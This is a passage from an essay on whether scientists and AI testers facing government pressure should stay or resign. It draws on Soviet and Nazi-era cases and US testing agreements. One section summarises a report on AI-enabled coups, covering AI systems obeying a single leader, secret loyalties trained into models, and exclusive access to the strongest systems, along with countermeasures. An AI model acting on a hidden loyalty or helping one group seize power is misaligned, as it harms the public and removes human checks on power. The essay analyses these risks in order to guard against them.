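Any fixed line can also be in the wrong place. A government that knows where it is can ask for everything just short of it, and staff who have promised to resign over one altered sentence may have to either break that promise or resign in a ruinous and largely symbolic protest.

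#### Staying inside against leaving

People who stay in their posts can often protect colleagues, research or evidence. Sergei Vavilov saved some geneticists' jobs, Hans Stubbe used his posts in East Germany to test Lysenko's claims, and the Sverdlovsk pathologists could keep their specimens only because they still worked there. Resigning in protest may achieve nothing, as Hermann Muller and Henry Dale found when they left the Soviet Academy.

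But people who stay also lend the institution their reputation. Max Planck's presence made the society look much as it had before 1933, and the geneticists who recanted in 1948 made the ban look like a scientific decision. Staying is easy to justify, because anyone can say a successor would be worse.

A tester deciding whether to stay could ask what specifically would be lost if they left. Good answers include access to records, protection for junior colleagues and the power to publish. "Influence" is a weaker answer unless the tester can name a recent decision it changed. Leaving makes more sense when several people go together and have somewhere to continue the work, as the dismissed German chemists did in the United States. If an evaluator abroad promised to hire testers who leave, it would therefore strengthen the position of those who stay.

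### What if AI replaces the people who might refuse?

A threat to resign works only if the employer needs the staff. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and these people have sometimes refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow to seize power, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

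Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of officials, analysts, programmers and eventually soldiers, a small group may no longer need many people's cooperation. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or company could staff an organisation with AI systems that obey that person alone.
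- Somebody with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden when the army or the government later used the model.
- A few people could have exclusive use of the strongest systems for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and so outmatch everyone else.

Developers and governments could set rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and train the systems to follow those rules even when senior leaders order otherwise. Outside experts could check models for secret loyalties, and strong security could stop insiders from tampering with them. Developers could tell the public what their models can do and how they are meant to behave. They could also share powerful systems with several independent bodies, such as courts and legislatures, so that no single group has them to itself. Armies could buy AI from more than one supplier.

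This argument is speculative, since nobody has yet staged such a coup. Soldiers and police do most of the physical work of holding power, so their refusal would still matter. But AI could reduce the leverage of office workers much sooner. If AI agents could have run the Bureau of Standards' tests in 1953, Sinclair Weeks might not have cared how many of its staff threatened to leave.

The proposed rules also have a weakness, because an AI system trained to obey the law would have helped enforce Germany's Civil Service Law of 1933. If the system is also meant to refuse unjust laws, somebody has to decide which laws are unjust, and that person gains a great deal of power. Whoever controls the training can also remove the refusals. Sharing the systems widely makes this harder to do in secret, but it also gives more people access to dangerous abilities. The same objection applies to sharing test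 results, though on a smaller scale.

### The price of being useful

German and Soviet physicists were able to keep their theories partly because the state needed their expertise, and AI testers now have some of the same protection. In May 2026 the US centre agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's directives, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre gained access to more models, but a month later officials told it to pause its public reports.

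But a science's usefulness to a government doesn't give that government a reason to warn the people in danger, and may give it a reason not to. Yuri Ovchinnikov won money for Soviet molecular biology by proposing to use it for weapons, and the science flourished in laboratories that could not report their accidents.

AI safety work is most at risk of capture where the same result helps both attackers and defenders. A team that measures how well a model breaks into computer networks can help a power company repair its network, but can also show an intelligence agency which model to use against a foreign network. The agency then has good reason to fund the team and keep its results secret, even from the owners of the vulnerable networks. The testers would keep their jobs and methods but would no longer warn anyone. Their best chance to prevent this is before the work begins, when the agency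 still needs their agreement and they can insist on a written duty to warn.
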